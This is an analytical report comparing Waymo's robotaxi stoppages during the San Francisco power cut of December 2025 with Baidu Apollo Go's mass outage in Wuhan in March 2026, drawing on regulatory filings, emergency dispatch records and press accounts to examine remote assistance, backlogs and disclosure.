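# The Waymo stoppages in San Francisco (December 2025) and the Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan (March 2026) compared

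## The two outages and the services involved

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Fortune reported two days later that driverless taxis (robotaxis) belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, had stopped at the dead lights or in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, according to its later filing with a state regulator (Waymo, 2026). The company parked its cars or called them back to their depots, and resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

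On the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan, in central China, stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and a traffic officer later said at least 100 cars were involved. The outage is often misdated to April because the police issued their notice early on Wednesday 1 April and the international press picked up the story that day.

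Apollo Go stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and the suspension lasted about four months. On 3 August, the news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that people could book again in three districts. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), riders in one suburban district completed trips, while riders in another could place an order but waited a long time for a car to accept it. In an early report, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) wrote that Apollo Go's customer service had described operations as already resumed. The later Chinese reports agree on a long suspension, so that statement was either mistaken or soon out of date.

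### How a robotaxi service works

On an ordinary trip, the car's sensors and software do all the driving, including choosing each manoeuvre, and nobody monitors the trip remotely. People get involved when something goes wrong or when the software cannot determine with enough confidence how to handle a situation.

In the second case, known as remote assistance, the car sends a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a course while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond to requests rather than watch particular cars, and whose advice the software may use or reject. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven American operators about the practice, likewise described remote workers who give approvals and clarifications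 while the automated system remains responsible for driving.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits in place until the answer arrives. The wait is normally short, but in San Francisco on 20 December, requests came in faster than Waymo's staff could answer them.

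A remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates the car in real time, while other remote staff only advise it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rules, *Express Terms* (2026), define the two jobs separately. Operators differ in how far they rely on remote staff, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) noted. The newsletter Changing Lanes places Waymo among the companies whose staff only advise, and Apollo Go among those whose staff can drive the car remotely. If that is right, Waymo's staff need the data link only long enough to answer a question, whereas Apollo Go's staff, when driving, need a fast and steady link for as long as they steer and cannot help if it fails.

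Passengers talk to different staff. Waymo's Rider Support contacts them when the car's software detects an interrupted trip, and they can also call through the car's screen or the phone app. Waymo's standing advice is to stay seated with the seatbelt fastened, though riders may leave if they think that is better. Apollo Go offers an SOS button, a screen and a customer service line. One Wuhan passenger's screen displayed a message telling him to keep his seatbelt on and saying that staff would arrive within about five minutes.

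When neither the software nor the remote staff can get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Company field crews or tow truck operators do this manual retrieval, and in practice so do police officers and firefighters who need the lane cleared. It is the slowest part of the service because a crew has to get through any traffic the car is holding up and can move only a limited number of cars in an hour.

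### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

Both companies run their cars at Level 4 of the driving automation scale, which goes from 0 to 5 and comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a human driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives without needing a human to take over, but only within a set range of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours of the day, called its operational design domain. A Level 5 car would not have those limits.

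Because nobody on board can take over, a Level 4 car must also be able to put itself into a minimal risk condition when a fault occurs or when it finds itself outside its permitted conditions. The California DMV's draft defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An older version of the rule described only a low-risk operating condition and did not mention stopping. Neither version specifies where the car should stop, so a car standing in its lane meets the definition, as does one parked at the kerb.

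A car that is waiting for an answer has not necessarily entered this state. Nothing in it need be broken, and it drives on when the answer comes. Accounts of the San Francisco outage sometimes blur the two. An industry source whom FintecDaily cited, for instance, attributed the Waymo stops to a "minimal risk" strategy, whereas Waymo described cars that were waiting for confirmation. For the driver behind, it makes no difference. It does affect the statistics, because California counts stops in two ways:

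- A *stoppage event*, the CPUC's category, is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. A remote answer counts as assistance, so most cars in this category may drive away by themselves.
- A *vehicle immobilization*, a category in the DMV's rules of April 2026, is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely.

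The idea behind the minimal risk condition is that a stationary car is safer than a moving car that can no longer navigate. This is usually true for one car on a city street, where the stop delays others only briefly. It is much less true on an elevated expressway, where traffic is fast, there may be no shoulder, and a passenger who gets out steps among moving cars. Wang interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Videos from that night showed other Apollo Go cars that drivers had hit from behind. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that affected cars should ideally pull over rather than stop in a live lane.

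Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition disables many units at the same time. A plan for one stopped car relies on traffic being able to get round it, someone answering the phone and a crew being free. When a hundred cars stop together, they block one another's recovery crews and their passengers all call the same support line. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) said the "safe stop" in Wuhan may have worked as intended in each car without accounting for how a mass stop would affect public traffic. San Francisco's agencies similarly argued that the risk grows with the size of the fleet.

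By this definition, both events were common-cause failures. In San Francisco, the shared condition was a power cut that Waymo did not cause, which then overloaded a shared resource, Waymo's remote staff. In Wuhan, the police suspected a fault in the system itself.

### Waymo and Apollo Go

Waymo began in 2009 as a secret project within Google and now carries passengers in several American states. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Much of that business is in California, where it was providing over a million passenger trips a month by September 2025. Most of the state's driverless testing and service has taken place in San Francisco.

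Baidu launched Apollo Go, in Chinese 萝卜快跑 (Luobo Kuaipao), in August 2021. By mid-2026 it operated in 28 cities, some of them outside China, and had begun road tests in Switzerland and London. Wuhan is its largest fully driverless zone in China, covering about 3,000 square kilometres. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) ranks Baidu as the largest robotaxi provider in the country, ahead of Pony AI and WeRide.

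### Who licenses them

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The DMV first decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and in which areas and conditions. A company that wants to carry passengers then applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has long licensed hired cars with drivers and treats robotaxis as part of the same trade. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision of September 2026, describes this sequence in its background section. If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company automatically loses its right to carry passengers. The CPUC authorised Waymo's driverless passenger service in San Francisco on 10 August 2023.

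An approval from August 2026 illustrates the split. Waymo wanted to serve more of Northern and Southern California and to introduce a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV approved the larger area and the vehicle. In a letter of 14 August, the CPUC (2026) then approved Waymo's updated Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how the company will protect its riders. The federal government regulates the safety of vehicles as products and collects crash reports, but it does not license taxi services in particular cities.

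The city has little say over robotaxi service. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request for commercial service across the city. It cited emergency calls about cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The CPUC approved the service anyway. Local officials do have some lesser powers. Emergency officials can message companies to have their cars avoid an area. Since 1 January 2026, twelve days after the blackout, police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, but the notice goes to the company, which passes it to the DMV.

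San Francisco has to ask the state for anything more. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency, SFMTA, requested mandatory emergency planning and access to stoppage data. It also remarked that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. Counties currently have no vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their areas. After the blackout, local politician Jackie Fielder wanted them to have one, Common Dreams reported.

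Cities have a larger role in China. Local governments run pilot programmes for driverless vehicles and review their safety, and companies expand city by city. National bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), can tighten the terms for every city at once, and they did so after the Wuhan outage by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles. In Wuhan, the traffic police dealt with the stopped cars and the municipal transport bureau spoke for the investigation.

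### What evidence exists

For San Francisco, there are detailed documents from two parties who disagree. Waymo published its first explanation within days, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and gave figures in its CPUC filing of 30 January 2026, including the number of stops its cars had logged. In the filing, Waymo answered questions from a judge at the commission and argued that the event raised no safety issue that the commission needed to address. Waymo chose which figures to include. It disclosed its stoppage total voluntarily but still claims confidentiality for the regular reports behind it, so the city cannot see where each car stopped or for how long.

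The city's filing of 13 February draws on emergency calls, fire dispatch records and reports from bus and tram operators. Staff made these records to run emergency and transit services on a very busy night, not to measure Waymo's performance, and the SFMTA warns that they leave out many incidents. They are most reliable for individual cases, where a dispatcher noted the time and place. Waymo counted stops and the city counted reports, so neither set of numbers can be used to correct the other directly. Another source is the public hearing that a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held on 2 March 2026, according to the SFCTA (the county transportation authority).

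The Wuhan record is much thinner. The main official source is a short notice in which police said that cars had stopped in the road, that the preliminary finding was a system failure, and that the investigation was continuing. In the version Firstpost carried, police also said that passengers had got out safely and no one was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, not to the notice. The rest is press reporting and passengers' accounts, such as those in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. These accounts are vivid and often give precise times, but they come from people who had reason to complain, and nobody has released vehicle logs or call records to check them against.

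The cause is the least well-documented part of the Wuhan outage. The 凤凰网 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, but names no source. Zhu called a communication breakdown likely, and the public evidence supports no stronger claim. On 2 April, an official of the Wuhan transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions. By early September 2026, no such report had appeared in the Chinese press, and Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong.

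## Waymo's account of why its cars stopped

Waymo has publicly explained the San Francisco stoppages four times. It published a blog post on 23 December 2025, three days after the power cut. Waymo lawyer Jack Stoddard took questions at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, and the company filed written answers on 30 January. On 2 March, three employees testified to a committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, whose *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) list them as Michael Magee, Chinmay Jain and Sam Cooper.

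Waymo's core explanation remained that remote staff fell behind on the cars' confirmation requests, but its tone changed. In the blog post, Waymo called the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights the main causes of gridlock in the city. By March its witnesses were apologising. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Cooper, who manages the incident response programme, took "full responsibility" for the gaps in communication on the evening of the power cut.

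### From a dark light to a stopped car

Waymo's cars usually treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but the company had set a low threshold for requesting confirmation first. According to the transcript of the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Stoddard said the company had designed its protocols early in its deployment, with a "bias" towards requesting confirmation. The protocols had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts. In a February letter to Senator Markey, which his office released with replies from Aurora (2026) and other operators, Waymo wrote that in an ambiguous situation the software may contact remote assistance as an extra safeguard, even when it could confidently proceed. Some of the cars in the queue on 20 December may therefore have been able to cross without an answer, but Waymo has not said how many.

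Waymo said in its January filing that some traffic lights were dark from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company began bringing some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

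It is not clear why the surge came at five o'clock, when lights had been dark for hours. Jain, a director of product management, told the supervisors that the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening had combined with the system's caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. The volume of requests depends on how many cars are out, how many dark lights each one meets and how often it needs confirmation, and any of these could have increased. Heavier traffic, for instance, could have made it harder for the software to work out whose turn it was. Waymo has published no figures that would separate these factors.

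Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge began. Cooper explained that staff did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because Waymo's protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Around this time, the company also learned that the power utility, PG&E, had been too optimistic about when power would return. In the blog post, Waymo had linked the pause to city officials' advice to stay off the streets. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* noted that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the road. These reasons are compatible, but Waymo has not said which was decisive.

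After the suspension, Waymo brought the cars back in waves, so the streets took time to clear. Some cars would have had to cross more junctions with traffic lights out on the way. City agencies received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm, according to the SFMTA. Stoddard acknowledged that some riders could not complete their trips.

Two of Waymo's statements are hard to reconcile. In the January filing, the company wrote that its cars wait at a dark junction until remote staff have dealt with the request. In its letter to Markey less than three weeks later, it wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Both can be true if requests at dark lights were among the few that needed a human answer. Or many cars may have resolved their own requests that evening, leaving only the harder cases in the queue.

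If a Waymo car cannot keep a stable link to remote staff, it looks for a safe place to pull over. On 20 December the links apparently worked but the staff were busy. Waymo has not mentioned a time limit after which a car waiting for a response would pull over. Aurora described something similar for its trucks, saying that if nobody responds to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That is easier for a truck on a freeway than for a car at the front of a city junction, which may only be able to move by crossing the junction.

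### How a backlog grows

A small staff shortage can quickly cause long waits. The following example uses illustrative numbers that do not come from Waymo.

Suppose ten agents each answer one request a minute. At nine requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At twelve a minute, 20% more than the agents can handle, the backlog grows by two cars a minute. After 30 minutes, 60 cars are waiting, and at ten answers a minute, the next car to join the queue waits six minutes.

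After ten minutes, the queue reaches 20 cars and the wait reaches two minutes. Every car that joins after that will stand still for more than two minutes, long enough for California to count it as a stoppage event.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose there are 600 cars on the road and each sends a request every 50 minutes on average while moving. Together they send twelve a minute. Once 100 of them are waiting, the other 500 send only ten a minute, which the agents can just manage. The queue therefore levels off with 100 cars, a sixth of the fleet, standing at junctions for about ten minutes each. The same effect slows the queue's growth from the start, so after half an hour about 45 cars would be waiting instead of 60.

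A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If 60 cars are waiting and requests fall back to nine a minute, agents who handle ten a minute need an hour to clear the queue. If new requests stop altogether, they need six minutes. An operator has far fewer cars to deal with if it acts early, and it clears the queue faster by cutting the number of requests than by waiting for demand to return to normal.

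The example leaves out traffic. A stopped car holds up the vehicles behind it, which may include other Waymo cars. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance's filing to the CPUC (2026) includes a photograph from that day of at least ten Waymo cars lined up on Broadway, on a stretch with a stop sign and no traffic light. Mark Gruberg, the taxi driver who wrote the filing, did not think congestion alone could explain so many cars on one street. He added that Waymo's cars sometimes do not enter a busy junction even when they could. Taxi drivers compete with Waymo, and one photograph cannot establish why the cars were there, but it is consistent with a problem that spread beyond the junctions with dark traffic lights.

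### What the figures count

Waymo's filing covers the hours from noon to 11 pm in the part of the city that the power cut affected. 829 Waymo cars were in the area at some point during those hours. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself.

The CPUC created this category in a 2024 decision on the data that robotaxi companies must report. It covers stops of at least 120 seconds that need outside assistance, and a car that stops this way more than once is counted each time. The 1,593 stops average about 1.9 for each of the 829 cars in the area, though some cars may have had none and others several.

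Several accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the SFCTA of over 1,500 stalled ones, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Frances Wang of the television station KGO correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco also reported the figure correctly, after a Waymo spokesperson pointed out that just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone.

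Waymo cautioned that not all of the stops happened at dark lights. Some may have had other causes, such as erratic driving by other people, heavier traffic, a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. The caveat is reasonable but does not fit the definition well, since a car stuck behind another vehicle does not normally need outside help to move on. Waymo explained in a footnote that an expert would have to review the stops by hand to be certain in every case whether remote help was necessary. The company did not estimate how many stops had other causes or give a figure for an ordinary Saturday, so the backlog may have caused nearly all of the 1,593 stops or considerably fewer.

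The definition also excludes stops of less than two minutes. Gruberg argued that these can cause long backups, especially when traffic lights are out and drivers are unsure how to proceed. Waymo published no count of them.

The 96% figure is the share of stops that ended with the car driving away by itself, whether after two minutes or forty. The rest ended in manual retrieval. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesperson, told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice more. Those 64 cases are just over 4% of the stops, so "over 96%" is slightly too high unless the company counted the two first-responder cases differently. More importantly, some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the flow of traffic, so fewer than 64 were blocking a lane.

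In the blog post, Waymo also wrote that its cars had "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. KQED reported this as 7,000 dark junctions crossed without incident, which is a stronger claim than Waymo's, because a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed could count as a success. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark lights, up to 23% of the crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The real share must be lower, because some stops had other causes. Most crossings evidently went smoothly, as Waymo maintains, but more than a thousand could still have involved long waits.

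### How many people were answering

Waymo stated that it has 70 remote operators on duty at any one time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated this correctly, but KQED wrote in its report on the March hearing that Waymo "employs" 70.

The total workforce must be several times larger, since the service runs around the clock. Waymo gave Markey examples of nine-hour shifts, three of which cover a day. Filling three shifts of 70 people every day would take nearly 300 employees if each worked five days a week, not counting holidays or sick leave. This is an estimate, as Waymo has not published a total.

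Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars each, but the agents form a common pool and usually spend only seconds on each request. The ratio also dates from February and covers all six metropolitan areas Waymo then served, so it is a poor guide to 20 December. The 70 include the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, the police and towing. Other agents are allowed to answer only the kinds of request for which they have passed a test. Unless Waymo called in extra staff, probably fewer than 70 people could answer a request about a dark traffic light that evening.

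About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Waymo's figures support this, at least for connection speed. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from the Philippines, both negligible compared with a wait of several minutes.

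The number of agents is the more serious issue. Waymo plans its staffing from records of how often cars send requests, broken down by city, time of day and expected mileage. Jain said the company could increase remote assistance to match demand. This planning works when cars run into difficulties independently, because total demand then stays fairly steady. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars can need the same answer within an hour. Gruberg had told the CPUC in January that no company could plausibly have enough remote operators for such emergencies, since they come without warning. He has a point, because keeping hundreds of people on standby for a rare event would be expensive. But a company can also put fewer cars on the road or have each one send fewer requests.

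Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers work between centres. Waymo described transferring work and adding agents, but did not mention taking cars off the road when staff become too busy.

Remote staff could not simply drive the waiting cars out of the way. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

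### The changes Waymo made

Waymo announced its first changes in the December blog post and described them more precisely in January. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there then have more information about what they are facing and send fewer requests. According to KGO's Wang, Jain said in March that during a regional outage the cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights.

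In the queue example, cutting requests from twelve to six a minute would leave the ten agents with time to spare, and no queue would form. Hiring more agents could also prevent a queue, but only if they were already working when the power failed.

With fewer confirmations, the cars decide alone at junctions where Waymo once thought a human check worthwhile. Whether this is a loss depends on how good their judgement is. Waymo says the cars correctly recognised dead lights in the vast majority of cases. Gruberg cited a local news site's account of online comments in which people described Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping. Nobody has verified these anecdotes, but they describe the kind of mistake that confirmation requests are meant to prevent.

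Both measures are also specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with blocked or damaged roads, and marking an area as blacked out would not resolve those requests. Waymo also described broader arrangements, including a team of incident managers on duty day and night and more than 100 specialists on call, but it did not explain what part they played on 20 December.

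Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had revised how its operations team responds to power cuts and had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had hired for this. According to the SFCTA, Waymo's witnesses also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Cooper promised a line of communication that would stay open throughout large events, since city dispatchers had struggled to get through in December. City departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages to its software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Another idea discussed was a partnership with a company such as the delivery service DoorDash, whose workers could help with stalled cars.

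In May, CPUC staff asked for more information about how Waymo would protect riders when its service breaks down. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) summarises the reply, which covered incident response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. Waymo's updated safety plan also describes a tool that lets Rider Support arrange a replacement car after an interrupted trip. The summary gives no staffing level or maximum response time.

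Waymo had already opposed mandatory response times for customer support in its comments of 13 February, which the union SEIU later included in its *Appendix to Complaint* (2026). Waymo argued that staffing needs change as a service grows. It also opposed uniform disaster plans for the industry, and wanted each company to write its own plan and decide how to run its cars in an emergency.

### What Waymo did not disclose

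The CPUC judge had asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action. The company said when requests surged and when the service stopped, but not how long any individual stop lasted. It had at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, which it considered a trade secret.

The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance said the January filing still omitted the number of confirmation requests, the response times, the number of cars stuck at junctions, and the lengths of the average and longest stops. In March, Waymo's witnesses again declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic. They also withheld the ratio of remote operators to cars and the date by which the company would have more capacity. Waymo had told Markey that its request rates and staffing ratios were confidential business information that would help competitors judge its engineering progress and growth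 plans. According to Axios, none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff assist their cars.

Outsiders could check Waymo's explanation if they had the number of requests and the response times. If both rose together from 5 pm, and most of the long stops were at dark traffic lights, the backlog would explain most of the stoppages. If many of the stops came earlier or elsewhere, something else was also wrong. Waymo's explanation has so far been plausible and consistent, but almost all the evidence for it comes from the company.

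How long the stops lasted matters just as much for the effect on the streets. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. If the average stop lasted ten minutes, the total was about 265 hours.

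## What San Francisco's emergency and transit records show

Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars blocked traffic, but the city's records give clock times for some of the worst cases. The SFMTA included these times in its filing of 13 February 2026, which it wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments after the CPUC asked how the stoppages affected first responders. The SFMTA was cautious about its evidence, and told the CPUC that preparing for future emergencies mattered more than precisely attributing the effects of this one.

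### How the city counted 42 incidents

SFMTA staff found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on 20 December. They found six for the previous Saturday, a more typical day.

Callers to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems, reported 32 of the incidents, and callers to the emergency number 911 reported seven. Fire department leaders reported three, as did operators on Muni, the SFMTA's bus and tram network. These figures add up to 45, presumably because some incidents were reported in more than one way.

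Staff counted each incident once, however many people called about it, and left out general complaints that named no location. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, a fifth mentioned emergency services, and many, but not all, mentioned traffic lights.

The SFMTA considers the count too low, because city staff put their main duties ahead of paperwork that evening. Waymo's own total also suggests an undercount. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about 38 for every incident in the city's count, though many were probably too short for anyone to call about.

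The reports probably also over-represent large jams. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that drivers would go round one stopped car, but that people would call 311 once several had stacked up. Many of the 311 calls concerned junctions on Fell, Oak and Market streets. If Brooks is right, the city heard less about single cars on quiet streets.

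The comparison with the previous Saturday could exaggerate the increase, because videos of stuck Waymo cars spread online that evening and may have made people who saw them more likely to report one. This might explain some of the extra calls, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise. The count also ends at midnight, so it excludes any calls from the following days, when the SFMTA noted that outages and stoppages continued.

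### Three fire and ambulance cases

The fire department's dispatch records identify three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its work.

Dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning PG&E substation at 2:18 pm. The first unit arrived two minutes later and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. More units were on their way, so firefighters had to move the car instead of doing their assigned jobs. The SFMTA did not say how long this took.

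At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car, then called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing contains nothing about the patient's condition, so it is unknown whether the delay caused harm.

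The third case was a fire near Saint Louis Alley and Grant Avenue, in Chinatown. Dispatchers sent firefighters at 5:32 pm, and the first unit arrived at 5:36. The city sent robotaxi companies messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37, but a Waymo car still blocked another unit on its way to the fire. At 5:43, dispatchers called the hotline about a car that was fully blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. One dispatcher was on hold by 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53.

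Mayor Daniel Lurie was in the emergency management department's offices at the time. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes his text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 he told her that a Waymo car was preventing a fire truck from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. The time and place in his message match the dispatch record.

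The SFCTA later wrote that Waymo cars had blocked firefighters responding to two fires. In both cases the first unit still arrived within four minutes, and the cars got in the way of the units that followed. On the available evidence, the ambulance case was the most serious of the three.

Waymo acknowledged such cases only in general terms. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Stoddard referred at the CPUC conference on 9 January to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles. In its written answers three weeks later, Waymo declined to speculate about first responders' experience and mentioned only two cars that responders had moved.

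### The hotline

Waymo has a hotline for first responders. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. The SFMTA wrote that the dispatchers were on hold for a large majority of that time, but that it could not document this in detail.

One call lasted 53 minutes, about a third of the total call time. The other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes each. The SFMTA did not say how many of the shorter calls got through and how many ended because the dispatcher gave up. Press reports usually describe the longest call as 53 minutes on hold, but according to the filing, the caller was on hold for most of that time. Either way, the wait was far longer than the 30 seconds a California law would allow from July 2026.

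The 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than its daily average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am, compared with an average of 507. Power cuts lead to emergency calls because they trap people in lifts and set off building alarms, and the SFMTA stated that the large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

Calls to the hotline occupied the equivalent of one dispatcher for about half of a five-hour period. That is a modest loss for a dispatch centre, but the same staff also provide radio support to police officers, firefighters and paramedics. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that a high volume of 911 calls can delay help for people in life-and-death situations, KQED reported. The city has not identified any emergency that its staff answered late because they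 were on hold with Waymo.

According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also made it slower to answer the hotline. If so, the backlog both left cars in the road and made it harder to ask Waymo to move them.

The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, officials sent several messages asking companies to keep their cars out of certain areas. Dispatchers then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo, averaging more than seven minutes each, compared with five in December, and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, which he had never needed to do before.

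The SFMTA did not explain why the centre was active that day, a Sunday. CBS News reported that protests against immigration enforcement turned violent in the Financial District that day and that someone vandalised a Waymo car. There was no citywide blackout to cause a surge in questions about dead traffic lights. The December backlog may have slowed the hotline, but Waymo already had trouble answering it in an emergency.

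In December, the mayor again got a faster response than the dispatchers. Carroll said the mayor reached an executive "pretty immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. He waited longer for useful information. Lurie sent five messages in three hours, listing locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset, and Mawakana at first replied with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 pm, after they had spoken by phone, she wrote that all the locations were clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm and were supposed to have told him.

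### Blocked buses and trams

Seven of the 42 incidents involved Muni vehicles, and in each one a stopped Waymo car blocked the way. One Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late as a result. Since Muni operators reported only three incidents, other people must have reported most of these seven. Controllers at the SFMTA's traffic management centre mentioned other cases that staff never recorded.

Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell quoted a 311 complaint from the city's records in which a passenger reported waiting almost 15 minutes to cross one junction because a Waymo car was blocking the bus and the rest of the lane. The SFMTA did not specify how many of the seven Muni vehicles were trams, which cannot steer round an obstacle.

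Waymo's effect on public transport across the city is much harder to determine. Buses would have run late on 20 December even without robotaxis, because many traffic lights were out. The SFMTA said it could not easily separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cars. In a blog post, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the blackout but acknowledged that delays in answering its cars had contributed to congestion.

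The individual cases are better evidence than the totals. In each case, a Waymo car blocked a particular bus or ambulance, and the city recorded how late that vehicle was. To estimate the effect on the whole network, an analyst would need to compare the time and place of every Waymo stop with the movements of buses and trams, and the city does not have those times and places.

### Waymo's account against the clock

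Waymo says that requests to its remote staff began to surge at about 5 pm and that it suspended service at about 5:55 pm. The ambulance and Grant Avenue cases happened between those times and fit the company's explanation. The car at the substation was in the way at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge, so a backlog of requests cannot explain it.

The first 311 complaint about a stalled Waymo car came at about 2:30 pm from Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, where the traffic light was out. Dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm. Carroll told the supervisors that her department had problems with the cars "almost immediately", but Waymo reported no notable difficulties in the first hours.

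The car at the substation may have stopped at a dead traffic light. PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive, over an hour before the firefighters arrived. But the fire scene could also have stopped it. Driverless cars had repeatedly got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews before the outage, and the city found six incidents on the ordinary Saturday a week earlier.

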